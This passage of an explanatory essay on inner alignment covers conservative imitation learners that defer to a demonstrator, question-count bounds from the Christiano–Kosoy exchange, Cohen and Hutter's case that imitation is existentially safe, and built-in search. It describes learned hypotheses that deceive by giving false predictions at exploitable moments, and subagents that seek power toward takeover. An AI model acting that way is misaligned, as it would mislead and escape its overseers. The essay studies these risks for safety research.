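In the earlier example, the harmful predictor was 40 bits shorter than the intended generator, and an ordinary Bayesian learner made four false predictions before the two had equal weight. With α at 10⁻¹³, the conservative learner would count the intended generator as plausible from the start. At each critical moment, it would ask the demonstrator with probability 99.9% and otherwise give the true answer, so none of its own actions would be false. After about nine answers from the demonstrator, the harmful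 predictor's weight would be too low for it to count as plausible.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agency in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The learner started with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Across 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, on roughly 4% of requests, and no client left.

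For the general case, they prove that if an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is a limit on how likely the learner can make it. The learner also asks questions less often over time. The proof doesn't need the world to reset after mistakes, but it assumes that the true demonstrator is among the learner's models. Developers also have to set α well below that model's initial probability, which they can only estimate. A lower α makes the learner safer, but the learner then asks more questions.

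### How many questions?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, presents the result as a limit on what a learned optimiser could achieve. In the discussion below it, Christiano described a difficult case. Suppose there are N equally weighted hypotheses, all but one of them harmful, and N important decisions. Each harmful hypothesis raises a false alarm at a different decision. The learner can't tell a false alarm from a real one without asking, so it may have to ask about every decision. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The usual Bayesian error bounds grow only with log(1/p).

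Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, replied with a simplified algorithm that shows where the overhead comes from. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every hypothesis below δ. The harmful hypotheses have a total prior probability of at most ε. In each round, p₀ is the total prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ is the total for those that predict 1.

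- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, the learner outputs 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise it asks the person and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

The harmful hypotheses can't change an answer that wins by more than ε, because removing all of them would leave the same winner. While the surviving total is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each question eliminates about half of the total. That takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. Afterwards a total of roughly ε remains, and each question may eliminate only one hypothesis with a weight of δ. The number of questions is therefore at most about

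$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)$$

Ignoring constant factors, the two terms might look like this:

| ε | δ | log₂(1/ε) | ε/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²² | 20 | 4 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | 20 | 1,024 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 20 | about a trillion |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 20 | about 10³⁰ |

Christiano accepted the result for Bayesian learners and people who answer predictably, and expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² if people's answers are partly random. But he gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, as in the last row, which would make the method useless. He also pointed out that an efficient algorithm probably runs one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to notice disagreements could multiply the computation needed for each answer by ε/δ. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many AI systems stop at once.

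The bound describes the worst case, in which the harmful weight is spread over a great many hypotheses that each lie at a different time. In Kosoy's version, one question would eliminate a single harmful hypothesis, even one with a trillion times the weight of the truth. Cohen expected many harmful hypotheses to lie at the same especially good opportunities, so one answer would eliminate them all. Nobody in the discussion had a way to calculate how the hypotheses would be distributed.

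The ratio ε/δ also measures how bad the prior is. It is large when the harmful hypotheses together have far more weight than the true one, either because some of them take fewer bits to describe or because there are so many of them. A better prior would reduce the ratio by giving the true hypothesis relatively more weight. Conservative imitation can make a prior's faults harmless by asking some questions if those faults are modest, but not if they are enormous. Kosoy was more optimistic than Christiano about the prior, expecting most of its biases to affect ε and δ in similar ways. For example, if a strange programming language lengthens every description, the harmful hypotheses lose weight along with the true one. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any gap left in a hand-designed prior.

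An ordinary network has only one set of parameters, so it doesn't come with a list of rival hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily the two learn. But if all the networks share the same faulty prior, they may agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is reassuring only if at least one of them has learned the right rule.

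### Is imitation safe without these precautions?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that did both would be such a terrible imitation that anybody could tell it from a person. They also try to rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, including Christiano's about agents in the universal prior and the 2019 argument about deceptive alignment.

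One of the six arguments is that good prediction requires a subagent that decides what to think about, with the goal of predicting accurately. On this argument, the subagent would try to take over the world, because power helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent needs a model of what its choices do. In the simplest model that fits its experience, its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction. A model in which they also affect the outside world needs extra parts that no past observation supports. The subagent would therefore have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

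They disagree with Christiano, arguing that "this is a sample from important and exploitable worlds" is a simpler hypothesis than one that adds intelligent beings to do the sampling. A similar objection is that a plain program could ignore unimportant data just as well as Christiano's aliens. If their argument is right, the best learned prior does not need an agent.

The basic argument is about a perfect imitator. An imperfect one could match people on almost every input and still fail on a rare one, as with the catastrophic answer that has probability 1/(10N). The reply about subagents is also weaker for a model that uses tools, because the results of its earlier actions appear in its later inputs and give it plenty of evidence that its actions affect the world. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation and say that other types of AI do worry them. Developers now follow pretraining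 with reinforcement learning, so the argument covers only part of the training of current language models. Restricting training to imitation would also make it hard for a system to do anything that its demonstrators can't.

### Building the search in

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that programmers could write the search algorithm themselves and use training only to learn the objective or the evaluations that the search uses. If the built-in search works well, training puts less pressure on the network to learn its own.

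Their toy model shows when this would help. With a thousand instances and f(x) = x², training produced 100 bits of learned search. If a hand-written search simply added 80 bits to every instance, the best amount of learned search would still be 100, because the extra bits would be there whatever training did. The result changes if optimisation is useful only up to a limit. If each instance needs 100 bits in total, the network needs 100 bits of learned search without the hand-written search, but only about 10 with its 80 bits, because tuned habits supply the other 10.

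A built-in search can reduce performance if it doesn't suit the task. In the Sokoban experiments, the network with a planning routine for grids performed far worse than the general network without one. Von Oswald's MesaNet, which has a built-in solver, performed much closer to its rivals on text but was still worse than a transformer at recalling facts.

Built-in search can also fail to remove the pressure. Leela Chess Zero has a hand-written search, but its network learned to look ahead anyway, because training rewarded it for reproducing the search's results in a single pass through the network. Developers could avoid this by not training the network on those results, but it would then lose that source of improvement.

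The objective also remains a problem. Programmers can see which score a hand-written search uses, which is an advantage over a search hidden in a network's parameters. But if the score comes from a trained network, a powerful search may find bad options that the network scores highly, as in the example of the hospital that cleaned its operating room forever.

### Narrower tasks

A developer could also restrict what each system has to do by training many specialised models instead of one general model. In the toy model, search hardly improved the total when there were few instances, so training would do little to favour it.

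A network trained on too few tasks may memorise them instead of learning a general prior, as in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. A network that only memorises cannot learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, so each new task would need its own data and training. Restricting the training tasks would therefore sacrifice much of what makes language models useful.

A task's narrowness is also hard to judge from outside. Sokoban is a single game with a single goal, but its levels vary so much that a network learned to plan, and probably to search, without examples of search to copy. A developer would have to limit the variety within each task as well as the number of tasks. And if the specialised models have to work together on something larger, the system that coordinates them has to handle the full variety of situations again.
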